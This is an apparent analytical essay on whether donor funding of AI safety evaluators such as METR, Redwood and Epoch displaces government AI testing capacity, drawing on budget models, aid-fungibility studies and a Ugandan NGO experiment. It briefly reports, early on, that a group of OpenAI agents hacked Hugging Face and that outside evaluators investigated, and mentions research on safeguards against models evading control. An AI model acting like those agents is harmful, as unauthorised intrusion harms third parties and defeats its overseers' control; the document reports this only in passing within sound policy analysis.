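# Does philanthropic funding of AI safety expertise displace government capacity?

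## What donors pay for, what governments run, and what crowding out means

AI safety expertise is the practical knowledge that lets someone outside an AI company find out what a model can do, judge how fast models are improving and advise a government on how to respond. Governments employ some people with this knowledge. Private donors, many with fortunes from the technology industry, pay for many of the others, usually through non-profit organisations. People in other fields have long asked whether such giving helps a government build its own capacity or replaces it. Nobody has yet measured the effect for AI. The closest measurements come from foreign aid, charities that run public services and older philanthropic programmes, all of which differ from AI in ways that limit how far their findings apply.

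Alexander Berger heads Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in the field. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he told Semafor's editor that the organisations that now scrutinise AI companies clearly would not exist without philanthropy. Governments have set up AI safety institutes, he said, but the institutes have struggled to keep staff. So he sees a lot of room for donors to pay for infrastructure and technical skill "before the government is ready to regulate". The people who learn the work this way, he added, "could then get hired by the regulators down the line".

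Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* made this argument in 2024. It called governments under-resourced and ill-equipped and concluded that philanthropists "can and must step in". Tom Barnes, who wrote it, had spent part of that year as an expert on loan to the British government. He also recommended that donors fund improvements in government capacity, so in his version of the argument, as in Berger's, that capacity is supposed to grow eventually.

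Even if all of Berger's facts are right, government capacity may not follow donor funding. A minister who can call a donor-funded laboratory and get a free answer has less reason to fight for a testing budget. A laboratory with a generous donor can also hire the people a regulator would need. If either effect is strong, early donor funding delays the public institution that Berger expects.

### What donors buy

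Much of the money goes to testing. Evaluators, which may be public, non-profit or commercial, test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. It assesses what agents can do and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. According to METR's *Why donate?*, its work includes the Frontier Risk Report, a pilot assessment of the risk from agents working inside AI companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Redwood Research, another non-profit, works on safeguards that should hold even when a model tries to get round them.

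In 2026 these two organisations did a job that many people would expect a public investigator to do. In July a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI chose Redwood and METR to analyse the breach. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that OpenAI let Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers work on its premises for six days.

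Donors also fund tools that public bodies then use. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives the example of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tests that Percy Liang of Stanford University built with a grant. National AI safety institutes adopted it, and it became a regular part of pre-release model testing.

Donors spend less on forecasting. Epoch AI gathers data on the computing power, cost and performance of AI systems and publishes the trends. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and experienced forecasters for their predictions. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, recommended $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of AI experts who forecast capabilities, adoption and economic effects. It recommended another $150,000 for a project that brings together forecasters who disagree about AI.

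Policy expertise is the loosest of the three categories. It includes the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which compiles data on AI investment and semiconductors for policymakers. It also includes work at RAND and the Center for New American Security, two American think tanks, on controls built into chips and on protecting a model's weights, the file of numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Coefficient Giving has funded all three. Donors also pay for people to work in policy. The Horizon Institute for Public Service finds policy placements for its fellows, and Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* recommends it to donors based on its 100% placement rate. A secondment is an arrangement in which an outside body places a person in a government office and pays some or all of their salary.

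### Who pays, and how much

Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, which mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training new people) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects the total for 2026 to exceed $1 billion, of which it committed $352 million in August.

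Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, is the best overview of the other funders. Manifund, itself a small grantmaker, tries to count only AI safety giving.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
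| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m |
| Five smaller funders together | about $17m | about $53m |

The rows add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting because a few of these funders pass money through one another. The 2026 figures are uncertain, since several entries are targets or upper limits. Longview has taken down the page announcing its $200 million, and by November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it said in June it was finalising. Large commitments also run over several years. Coefficient's newest money for Redwood, more than $70 million, covers two years, and its $68 million for Epoch covers three.

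Sources also differ in how they count donations. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because Manifund counts the whole of two grant funds. Berger told Smith that Coefficient would give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, and TNW reports that about half of this goes to global health charities. If more than $1 billion also goes to AI, nothing is left for biosecurity or farm animals, which Coefficient also funds. Presumably some of these figures count promises and others count payments.

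A bigger difficulty for the question of displacement is that none of the totals separates evaluation, forecasting and policy advice from other AI safety work. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, meaning research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts technical safety research alone at $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. Without donors, much of that research would sit in universities or companies, and no government agency would be the obvious alternative. Only an unknown fraction of the headline total could therefore plausibly displace a public budget.

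Epoch AI and METR, by their own accounts, depend on their donors in different ways. Epoch AI's *Funders* is a dated list of gifts of $70,000 or more. Coefficient's gifts since June 2022 total about $47.8 million, some 96% of the value of all donations with a stated sum. METR thanks many foundations and individuals, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but does not name Coefficient. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models.

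METR also lists the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, among its funders, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Epoch has consulted for the same office and for the British technology ministry, as well as for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other companies. Epoch tries to charge at least what an industry consultant would, to avoid accidentally subsidising its clients. This matters because an agency that pays full price for outside advice has a budget line for the work and can compare it with the cost of hiring, neither of which is true when the advice is free.

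### What governments run

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the British government's AI testing and research body. It funds outside groups such as METR and also draws on outside money. According to Manifund, philanthropic funds, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of its Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million.

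Its American counterpart, CAISSI, is the US Commerce Department's testing centre. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. It has since been renamed again. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

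The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and, under the EU's AI Act, supervises the companies that make general-purpose AI models. It pays for outside technical help, including from METR on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems.

When a non-profit tests the same kinds of model for the same kinds of danger as one of these offices, this is parallel provision, meaning that a non-state body delivers a service alongside or in place of the government's own. The dispute is over whether the non-profit's work adds to the government's or replaces it, and parallel provision by itself does not show which.

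### The money that may be coming

Present totals could soon look small. In May, Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated how much charitable money would come out of OpenAI and Anthropic once their shares are easy to sell (*The third wave of American philanthropy*, 2026). She described her three-part method as napkin math.

- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. At a company value of $850 billion, that is about $220 billion.
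- Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. If they hold 13% of a company worth $900 billion, the pledge comes to about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees have a generous donation-matching scheme. An earlier estimate put $20–40 billion into their charitable accounts when the company was worth $350 billion, and Ransohoff raised this to $60 billion. Scaling the earlier estimate in proportion to the share price would give $51–103 billion, so her figure is near the low end.

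Together, these come to $370 billion. She then assumed that the owners would want to spend 10% a year, which is more than the 5–9% that foundations usually pay out and less than the 20–25% usual for donor-advised funds. These funds are accounts that give donors a tax deduction immediately and let them choose the charities later. The result is $37 billion a year, compared with total American giving of about $600 billion. If both companies doubled in value and the donors spent 15%, it would be around $100 billion. Ransohoff also noted that the figure could be lower if the companies do badly, the share listings are delayed, or the donors become cautious.

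Berger and Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who studies philanthropy, discussed these numbers in July in a public conversation, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?* Berger thought the order of magnitude was reasonable and the 10% not crazy. But he questioned the inputs because both depend on the valuations of two volatile companies, so the true range is much wider than one number suggests.

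Reich went further and thought the estimate might be far too high. In earlier waves of new wealth, he said, the rich gave away 1% or 1.5% a year. Donor-advised funds have no minimum payout, and private foundations need to spend only 5%. On Ransohoff's $370 billion, a rate of 5% would yield $18.5 billion a year, and 1.5% would yield about $5.6 billion. The second figure is probably too low, since Reich's rate seems to describe giving as a share of everything rich people own, whereas a large part of Ransohoff's total is already in a foundation. Berger also objected that donor-advised funds pay out about 20% on average. Reich replied that many accounts could still sit untouched despite that average. He allowed that the estimate could also be too low, because people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have every reason to spend now.

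Only part of any such sum would go to AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model posted on a forum, estimates that part at $6.84 billion a year, with large amounts starting to flow in 2028. The estimate is a guess based on guesses like Ransohoff's. Still, it is nearly four times what Manifund expects for 2026, and it would be very large compared with a government division that reporters call tiny.

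TNW points out that if AI shares fall, the budget for scrutinising AI companies shrinks too, perhaps just when scrutiny is most useful. A government that had come to rely on donor-funded evaluators would then have to do more of the evaluation itself, and might not be able to. Reich complained that Ransohoff's essay describes donors, intermediaries and non-profit founders but leaves out government. He argued that a successful programme can reach everyone permanently only through the market or, more likely, the state.

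### Crowding out and the missing comparison

State capacity is a government's lasting ability to do a job itself, using its own staff, budget, skills, legal powers and routines that survive a change of leaders. METR has some of these, mainly staff and skills, but it examines a company's systems on terms the company has agreed to. A government that hired all of METR's staff would have more people but would not gain the legal right to inspect those systems.

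Crowding out means that government does less of something than it would have done if donors had not paid for it. Crowding in means that government does more. Both definitions compare what happened with what would have happened without the donors' money. Nobody can observe the latter, which is easy to forget when the visible facts seem to point to an effect.

Suppose a country has an AI testing agency with 20 staff and a laboratory with 60 staff that donors fund and that would not exist without them. These staff counts can't show whether the laboratory has taken over the agency's job or is filling a gap the government left. To tell the difference, we would need to know how many people the agency would employ if the laboratory had never opened.

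| Agency staff without the donors | Agency staff now | Change in public staff | Change in total staff, agency and laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 30 fewer | 30 more |
| 20 | 20 | none | 60 more |
| 5 | 20 | 15 more | 75 more |

If the government would have funded 50 posts without the donors, the donors have crowded out 30 of them. The finance ministry may have set aside money for those posts, then spent it on border guards after hearing about the laboratory. Economists use the term fungibility for how easily a government can move its own money elsewhere when a donor pays for a purpose. The switch need not be announced, and the officials who make it may not see it as a response to the donors. If the government would have funded only 5 posts, the donors have crowded in 15, say because the laboratory's findings alarmed parliament or because its former employees were available to hire.

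Donors like Berger look for work that government is neglecting, so they tend to fund work where agencies are weak. A survey of many countries could therefore find the most active donors alongside the weakest agencies, even if the donations had no effect on any government. Showing crowding out requires evidence of what government would have done without the donors. Such evidence could be a budget that fell when a grant arrived, or a comparison of similar places where donors came to some and not to others for reasons unrelated to the strength of the agency.

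### Total capacity, public capacity and what lasts

People who argue about donors and AI safety often answer different questions: whether a society has more expertise in total, whether its government has more, and whether the government keeps what it has gained.

Berger's claim that Redwood would not exist without philanthropy is about the total number of experts. He is very likely right, but the total can rise while government capacity falls. In the table's top row, the country has 30 more experts than it would have had and the government has 30 fewer. The total would be lower only if the agency would otherwise have grown beyond 80 people, which is hard to imagine where governments were slow to begin. A headcount somewhat overstates the donors' contribution, because an expert with the legal power to demand documents is worth more to the public than an equally clever one who has to ask. But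 the claim that donors have added to the world's stock of AI safety expertise is about the safest one in this debate.

Berger's remark about regulators later hiring these people is a prediction about public capacity, and the figures that donors and training programmes publish do not test it well. Founders Pledge found that every Horizon fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in "policy and public service roles", which can include jobs at think tanks as well as ministries. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers that Coefficient supports, reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security, but this includes people at AI companies as well as in government. Neither figure gives the number of civil servants, and even that number would need a comparison, since some of these people might have joined the government anyway.

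He also observes that the public institutes have trouble keeping staff. That could be a reason for donors to employ the experts government cannot keep, but it could also be partly a result of donors employing them.

Whether public capacity lasts depends on what happens after donors stop funding. A handover is the transfer of a donor-started function to a government that pays for it and runs it. In the bottom row of the table, the agency has grown from 5 people to 20, but that growth could be temporary. Suppose the new staff run the laboratory's software and refer their hardest cases to the laboratory. The donor then loses interest and the laboratory closes. Its software goes out of date, and a new minister who never asked for the agency cuts it back to 5 people. An evaluator who visited in the third year would have reported crowding in, but by the eighth year the added staff would be gone.

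Public capacity can also disappear for reasons unrelated to donors. The American centre has changed its name twice since the start of 2025 and has no permanent leader. If it shrinks further, competition from donor-funded rivals will be one of several possible causes.

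## Whether donor money replaces public budgets

Donors can weaken a public agency most directly through its budget. A finance minister who learns that a foundation already pays for AI testing can move some of the agency's money to roads or schools. How much the minister moves should depend on how closely the foundation's work resembles the agency's, and a small model gives the exact relationship.

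### The finance minister's choice

Suppose a government has a budget of Y and spends g of it on AI testing. Donors spend a further d. The government values the total, g + d, without caring who supplies it, and it also values whatever else it could buy with the remaining Y − g. If α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to testing, it picks the g that maximises

(1 − α) ln(Y − g) + α ln(g + d).

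The logarithms build in diminishing returns: the tenth million for any purpose matters less than the first. At the best choice of g an extra dollar is worth the same in either use, so (1 − α)/(Y − g) = α/(g + d). Rearranging gives

g = αY − (1 − α)d.

If Y = 100 and α = 0.2, the government spends 20 on testing without donors. When donors give 10 for testing, the government cuts its own testing budget to 12 and puts the other 8 into roads and schools. Total spending on testing rises only from 20 to 22.

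The outcome would have been the same if the donors had given the government 10 in cash with no conditions. The government would then have had 110 and spent a fifth of it, 22, on testing and 88 on everything else. The gift is fully fungible because earmarking it for testing has no effect on spending.

In this model, each dollar donors give displaces 1 − α dollars of public money, where α is the purpose's weight in the budget, so displacement is greatest for purposes with a small share. If the weight is one in a thousand, the government withdraws 99.9 cents for every dollar donated. AI testing is a tiny share of any national budget, so if the model is right about it, donations are replacing public money almost dollar for dollar.

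The formula stops applying when g reaches zero, which happens here once donors give 25. The government then has nothing left to cut, so every further donor dollar adds a full dollar to the total. A government that spent nothing on testing before the donors arrived has no budget to cut either, but donations can still reduce what it spends later. Suppose its α is 0 today and rises to 0.2 after a serious AI accident. Without donors, it would open an agency with a budget of 20. If donors already give 10, the budget would be 12, and if they already give 25 or more, it would not open the agency. This crowding out would not appear as a budget cut. It is the case to worry about if donors follow Berger's advice and pay for technical skill before governments are ready to regulate.

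### The neutrality theorems

Economists first proved results of this kind about the opposite problem, whether public spending displaces private gifts. Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, considered donors who give because they care how well off the recipients are. If the government taxes these donors a little more and gives the money to the recipients, the donors cut their gifts by a dollar for every dollar transferred, so the recipients gain nothing until the donors have stopped giving.

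A year later, in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, Warr (1983) extended the argument to any single public good that people pay for voluntarily. Roughly, the proof starts from the fact that each contributor's spending on private goods depends only on prices and the total supply of the public good, and the rest of their income goes to the public good. When everyone's budgets are added up, the individual incomes drop out, and total income alone determines total supply. So moving a dollar from one contributor to another changes how much each gives, but not the total supply or anyone's private spending. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, generalised this and showed that under very weak assumptions such a model has only one equilibrium, so the result doesn't depend on which of several outcomes people reach.

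The government and the donors in the model above behave like two of Warr's contributors. If 10 moves from the government's budget to a donor who spends all of it on testing, the government has 90 left. By the formula, it then spends 18 − 8 = 10 on testing, so total spending on testing is still 20.

The theorems hold under narrow conditions. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* that the money must move between people who already contribute, and that all of them must still be contributing afterwards. A government that spends nothing on AI testing isn't a contributor, so neutrality doesn't apply to it. The theorems also assume that people care about the total and not about their own part in it. In *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, Andreoni (1990) called the resulting predictions "very extreme and implausible" and proposed that people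 also enjoy the act of giving. Ministers plausibly have a similar motive. A minister who wants credit for founding a national institute gets none from somebody else's laboratory, and so would cut public spending by less than the formula implies.

Warr also noted that his proof does not extend directly to two or more separate public goods. Cornes and Itaya (2004) studied that case in *Models with Two or More Public Goods* and found that voluntary contributors typically supply too little and the wrong mix of goods. This limit may be the most relevant one for AI, since a charity's tests and a regulator's inspections are arguably different goods.

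### When the two kinds of spending need each other

The model adds g to d, which assumes that a public dollar and a donor dollar buy the same thing. Suppose instead that useful testing is the product of powers of g and d, most simply g × d. With the same government preferences, the best choice of g then doesn't depend on d, because two effects cancel exactly. More donor money makes each public dollar more productive, which is a reason to spend more, but it also means the government already has more of what it wants, which is a reason to spend less.

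Or suppose the work needs public and private money in a fixed ratio, say one to one. A public dollar without a matching donor dollar then buys nothing, so the government matches donations up to 20, the most it would want to spend.

| Donors spend | Government spends if the two are interchangeable | Government spends if output is g × d | Government spends if the work needs equal amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
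| 5 | 16 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 12 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and it equals 1 in the product case. With the preferences used here, donor money crowds out government spending when the elasticity is above 1 and crowds it in when the elasticity is below 1. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether donors displace public budgets, because the same minister with the same priorities might close an agency or double its budget, depending on what the donor money buys.

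### What happened with health aid

Researchers have had their best chance to measure this effect in foreign aid for health, because the sums are large and international organisations record both aid and public spending. In *Public financing of health in developing countries*, Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010) studied 111 countries from 1995 to 2006. They estimated what each government spent on health from its own revenue by subtracting the aid it received from its total health spending. They then examined how this spending changed with aid, controlling for national income, the size of government, debt relief and HIV prevalence.

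Within about a year, governments spent 46 cents less of their own money on health for every dollar of health aid they received, or 43 cents less in a second dataset. After correcting for budgets carrying over from one year to the next, Lu and colleagues estimate the full effect at $1.14 and $1.01, respectively. African leaders pledged in 2001 to devote 15% of their budgets to health. In the simple model, a government that gave health this share would displace 85 cents of each dollar, which lies between the short-run and long-run estimates.

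Aid to NGOs showed the opposite pattern. For each dollar of NGO aid, governments spent 58 to 69 cents more of their own money on health, or $1.36 to $1.72 more after the same correction. This held among low-income countries and within sub-Saharan Africa. Lu and colleagues had no evidence of how NGO aid might raise government spending. NGO clinics might send patients on to public hospitals, or NGOs might lobby for bigger health budgets. Donors may also prefer to work through NGOs in countries where public health spending is already growing, in which case the aid did not cause the increase.

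That uncertainty matters a lot here because donors to AI safety mostly fund non-profits and seldom fund governments. Taken at face value, the result would suggest that their money is leading governments to spend more. In a commentary quoted by the Mail & Guardian, Devi Sridhar and Ngaire Woods of Oxford University worried that people would draw "two rather crude conclusions" from the study, that aid harms health budgets when it goes to governments and helps them when it goes to NGOs.

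The data were also weak. More than a third of the World Health Organization's figures for government health spending were missing, and Lu and colleagues filled the gaps statistically. The figures countries reported to the WHO and to the International Monetary Fund were supposed to measure the same thing, but their correlation was only 0.65. Because the researchers calculated domestic spending by subtracting aid that passed through the treasury, any aid they wrongly included would make domestic spending look lower than it was.

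#### The dispute over cause

David Roodman accepted that health aid might be correlated with lower government health spending, but doubted that the aid caused it. In the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012), he suggested that governments which spend little on health may attract more health aid. The same problem arises with AI safety donors who look for neglected work, since they may choose areas where governments already spend little.

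Lu and colleagues used instruments, mostly earlier values of the same variables, to try to isolate the part of aid that current health budgets can't have influenced. But using too many instruments weakens the standard test of whether they are valid. Roodman obtained the data, cut the number of instruments, and found that they began to fail the test. He also objected that if health aid were completely fungible, the large American programme for treating HIV would not have put a single extra person on treatment, which he said "doesn't ring true". He guessed that fungibility lies somewhere between 0 and 100% and varies with time, place and purpose.

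In May 2012 Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid also challenged the displacement result, publishing a reanalysis that attributed it to a few outliers. They withdrew the reanalysis the following month. *Retraction* (Batniji and Bendavid 2012) explains that they had meant to control for fixed differences between countries, but the results they printed came from a regression without that control. When they ran the regression with the control, they found an effect similar in size and significance to the original. Their reanalysis therefore can't count as evidence against displacement. The corrected version doesn't answer Roodman either, since it repeats the correlation without showing what causes it.

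Two short articles in January 2013 brought the sides closer. Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, including two of the original researchers, maintained in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed to Fully Measure the Displacement* (2013) that aid displaces government spending on average. But they conceded that nobody knew whether governments restore their own spending when aid falls. If they don't, a temporary gift could leave a public budget permanently smaller.

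Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, stressed how much countries differ. In some, domestic health spending rose along with aid. They cited a study suggesting that governments in Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand spent more of their own money on HIV as donors spent more. They proposed, as a hypothesis to test, that a government may keep its money in place when aid extends an existing programme, and move it when aid pays for something the government was already buying. This explanation matches the difference between the columns of the table.

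A government that moves health money into clean water may benefit its citizens. One analysis found that aid diverted from its intended purpose did no worse than aid that wasn't, judged by growth, infant mortality and spending that helps the poor. Similarly, a ministry that leaves model testing to charities and spends the savings on hospitals may be choosing sensibly, but it isn't building any capacity to test models.

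#### Aid that never enters the budget

Much aid never reaches the recipient's treasury. Donors pay a foreign adviser or run a training course themselves, and this spending does not appear in the government's accounts. Van de Sijpe (2013), in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, argued that earlier researchers had biased their estimates by mixing this off-budget aid with money that governments receive and spend. He separated the two in data on education and health, using technical cooperation, which is largely the supply of experts and training, as his measure of off-budget aid. He found that it displaced at most a small amount of public spending.

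Technical cooperation looks most like what AI safety donors fund of any aid in the literature, because it provides experts whom donors pay directly.

The most recent study, Federspiel and Borghi's *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (2026), found a similar pattern in 105 countries from 2005 to 2019. When health aid through the public sector rose by 1% relative to GDP, governments' own health spending fell by 0.026% relative to GDP. When the aid went through NGOs and private bodies, the study found neither a fall nor a rise in government spending, whereas Lu and colleagues had found a rise.

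At the average levels in Federspiel and Borghi's data, an effect of 0.026% means roughly 16 cents less public money for each extra dollar of aid after a year. The percentage looks small partly because health aid is so much smaller than domestic health spending. If last year's budget shapes this year's as strongly as they estimate, the long-run figure is around 50 cents, about half of what Lu and colleagues found. The estimate is fragile, though. The effect disappeared when Federspiel and Borghi measured spending per person instead of relative to GDP, and it changed with some technical choices in the method.

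One suggested explanation for why aid to NGOs doesn't displace public spending is that finance ministries may not notice money that goes straight to a charity. This wouldn't apply to AI, because METR publishes its work, AISI helps to fund it, and the officials who would draw up a testing budget know that it exists. The finding therefore offers AI donors little reassurance if this explanation is right, and more if the reason is that NGOs do work governments weren't going to do.

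### Gifts to public colleges and charities

Most governments that run AI testing agencies are rich, unlike those that depend on aid, so American higher education is a closer match in that respect. In *Does the Government Free Ride?*, Becker and Lindsay (1994) asked whether a state saves its own money when private donors support a service it would otherwise fund.

Sav (2012), in *Government Free Riding in the Public Provision of Higher Education*, studied more than 1,000 public colleges and universities and found that states cut their funding by 83 cents for each dollar of private gifts. The cut was 71 cents at research universities that award doctorates, 87 cents at colleges whose highest degree is a master's, and $1.10 at two-year colleges. Sav compares the overall figure with 45 cents in the 1960s and $1.07 in the 1980s.

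These are large effects, in a rich country, and close to what the simple model predicts for interchangeable money. College funding is close to interchangeable, because gifts and state grants both help pay for the same institution. But some of the causation probably runs the other way, since a college that loses state money has good reason to ask its alumni for more. *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2010) found that when charities receive government grants and donations then fall, at least 70% of the fall happens because the charities put less effort into fundraising. If organisations ask less when public money arrives, they presumably ask more when it goes away. The $1.10 figure is another reason for caution, because a legislature that was only reacting to gifts would have no obvious motive to take back more than the whole gift.

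Results for charities in general are much weaker. Heutel (2009), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, used the tax returns of American non-profits to test whether donations and government grants affect each other. Donations seemed to reduce grants, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the version published in 2014 reports no evidence of an effect. He also found that grants attract donations, especially to young charities. He suggests that donors who know little about a new organisation take a government grant as a sign of quality.

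Heutel asked whether donations to a charity change the government's grants to that charity. The AI equivalent is whether donations to METR make AISI less willing to fund it. Even if donations didn't affect those grants, they could still shrink AISI's own laboratory, so his result is only mildly reassuring.

In the NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, James Andreoni describes a bias that will also affect any estimate for AI. After a natural disaster, donors and governments both give more to the Red Cross, so it looks as though one encouraged the other. Frightening AI incidents could create the same bias. If foundations and ministries both spend more after agents break into a company's systems, the increases will look like crowding in even if the donors held the public budget down. Donors also tend to seek out neglected work, which biases the estimate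 the other way, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

### Which assumption fits AI testing

Some donor-funded work is nearly interchangeable with a public agency's. If a non-profit runs a set of hacking tests on a new model and publishes the scores, an agency that runs the same tests a week later learns little. Shared tools like Cybench are an even clearer case, because once someone has built the tests, no agency needs to pay to build them again.

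Public goods of this kind also cross borders, since a published evaluation is as useful in London as in Brussels. Suppose three governments like the one in the example each count the donors' 10 as testing they no longer need to buy, and ignore what the other two do. Each cuts its budget by 8, so a gift of 10 reduces public spending by 24. Each country still has access to more testing, 22 instead of 20, but the three agencies together are 40% smaller.

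Other work looks much more like the columns of the table where donors do no harm. A regulator needs reliable tests to know when to use its legal powers, and a charity with excellent tests can't compel anyone to act on the results. Better private tests therefore make the regulator's staff more valuable. The EU AI Office's decision to pay METR for advice on loss of control is consistent with this, though a single contract is weak evidence. An agency also needs people who can judge outside reports before a minister relies on them, and it needs more of these people as the number of reports grows.

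Because an agency does both kinds of work, its total budget can conceal a cut to one of them. Suppose the weight of 0.2 is split equally between testing, where donor money is interchangeable with public money, and enforcement, which only the government can do. Without donors, the government spends 10 on each. If donors spend 10 on testing, the government's best response is to cut its own testing from 10 to 1 and raise enforcement from 10 to 11. Its combined budget falls to 12, as in the first example, but the entire cut comes from testing, leaving the agency with more lawyers and inspectors and almost nobody who can test a model.

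This mixed case seems to describe AI testing best, although that judgment rests on reasoning about the work, not on budget data. Researchers have only a handful of agencies to study, all a few years old, so they can't repeat for AI what Lu and colleagues did with 111 countries. The aid evidence on technical cooperation and NGOs suggests that displacement is often small, but the college evidence shows that it might be large where gifts and public money pay for the same thing. The budget most at risk is therefore the one for an agency's own technical testing, especially in countries that don't have one yet.

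## Competition for scarce experts

A government can lose the ability to test AI systems, even if its testing budget stays the same, when its experts leave for other employers. Suppose an agency has £2 million for salaries and employs 20 testers at £100,000 each. A donor-funded laboratory then opens nearby and offers £125,000. If the agency matches that salary, it can afford only 16 testers. If civil service pay rules prevent it from doing so, it keeps its 20 posts, but some are left vacant.

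How long the shortage lasts depends on how quickly other people can learn the work. If a good programmer can become a tester in six months, higher pay will draw in newcomers and both employers will soon fill their posts. If the job takes ten years of research experience, the number of testers is close to fixed for now, so each one the laboratory hires leaves another employer with one fewer. That employer could be the agency, a university or an AI company, and much of the argument about AI depends on which it is.

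### A randomised test in Uganda

The best measurement of this effect comes from a study of village health workers. In *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda*, Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian (2020) studied what happened when one of the world's largest NGOs began offering basic health care in rural areas, about a year after the government did.

The government wanted two volunteers in every village to visit homes with pregnant women or young children, give advice and hand out basic medicines. When the NGO arrived, just over half of the villages in the study had one volunteer and none had two. The NGO recruited people for nearly identical part-time work, but they also sold soap and other household goods on their visits and earned about $19 a month in commission.

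In June 2010 the NGO entered 66 of the 127 villages, chosen at random. Surveyors visited households in May 2010 and again in December 2012. One of the three researchers ran the randomisation and the surveys as part of the NGO's own evaluation. Because the choice was random, later differences between the villages the NGO entered and the rest are effects of its arrival. This also holds within the 73 villages that had a government health worker at the start, and within the 54 that had none.

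| Effect of the NGO's arrival | Villages with a government health worker | Villages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Government health workers per village | 0.47 fewer | no clear change |
| All health workers per village | 0.49 more | 0.87 more |
| Households that got care from a government worker | down 25.2 percentage points | no clear change |
| Households that got care from any health worker | down 13.8 points | up 31.1 points |
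| Chance that the local school had opened in the past week | no clear change | down 5.2 points |

The NGO found a recruit in almost every village. In about half of the villages that already had a government worker, it hired that worker. Across all the villages that started with a government worker, the average number of health workers rose, but the share of households receiving any care fell from about 59% to 45%. When the NGO hired a second person, she often visited homes that the government worker was already visiting, and when it hired the government worker instead, some of the homes she used to visit apparently no longer received any visits.

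In the villages without a government worker, the NGO brought care to many more households. Infant mortality fell too, though the size of the fall is doubtful. Deserranno and colleagues estimate 84 fewer deaths per 1,000 births, from a level of 117, after adjusting for village features such as size and wealth. Without the adjustment, the estimate is 29 fewer deaths per 1,000, which could be due to chance.

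In these same villages, the chance that the local school had opened on at least one day in the past week fell from about 89% to 84%, and slightly fewer children attended. Deserranno and colleagues think the NGO was giving teachers part-time work, since teachers were the other skilled people in the village. The closures are an experimental result, but this explanation is an inference because the researchers had no data on teachers.

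Infant mortality rose by about 64 deaths per 1,000 births in villages where the NGO hired the government worker, and fell by about 39 where it hired someone else. But the researchers didn't randomise whom the NGO hired. It tended to hire the government worker in smaller villages, which may have differed in other ways that the researchers couldn't measure. The experiment therefore shows that the NGO's arrival removed government workers, but gives only weaker evidence that infants died as a result.

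Deserranno and colleagues point to the NGO's commission to explain why the same woman would do less good after changing employers. The commission rewarded selling soap and paid nothing for health care. Surveys from elsewhere in Uganda suggest that the NGO's workers spent roughly three to five hours a week on free health care, compared with ten for government volunteers. The volunteers who applied to the NGO also cared more about money than those who didn't. Organizations that evaluate AI pay their staff to evaluate it, so this part of the harm probably doesn't apply to them.

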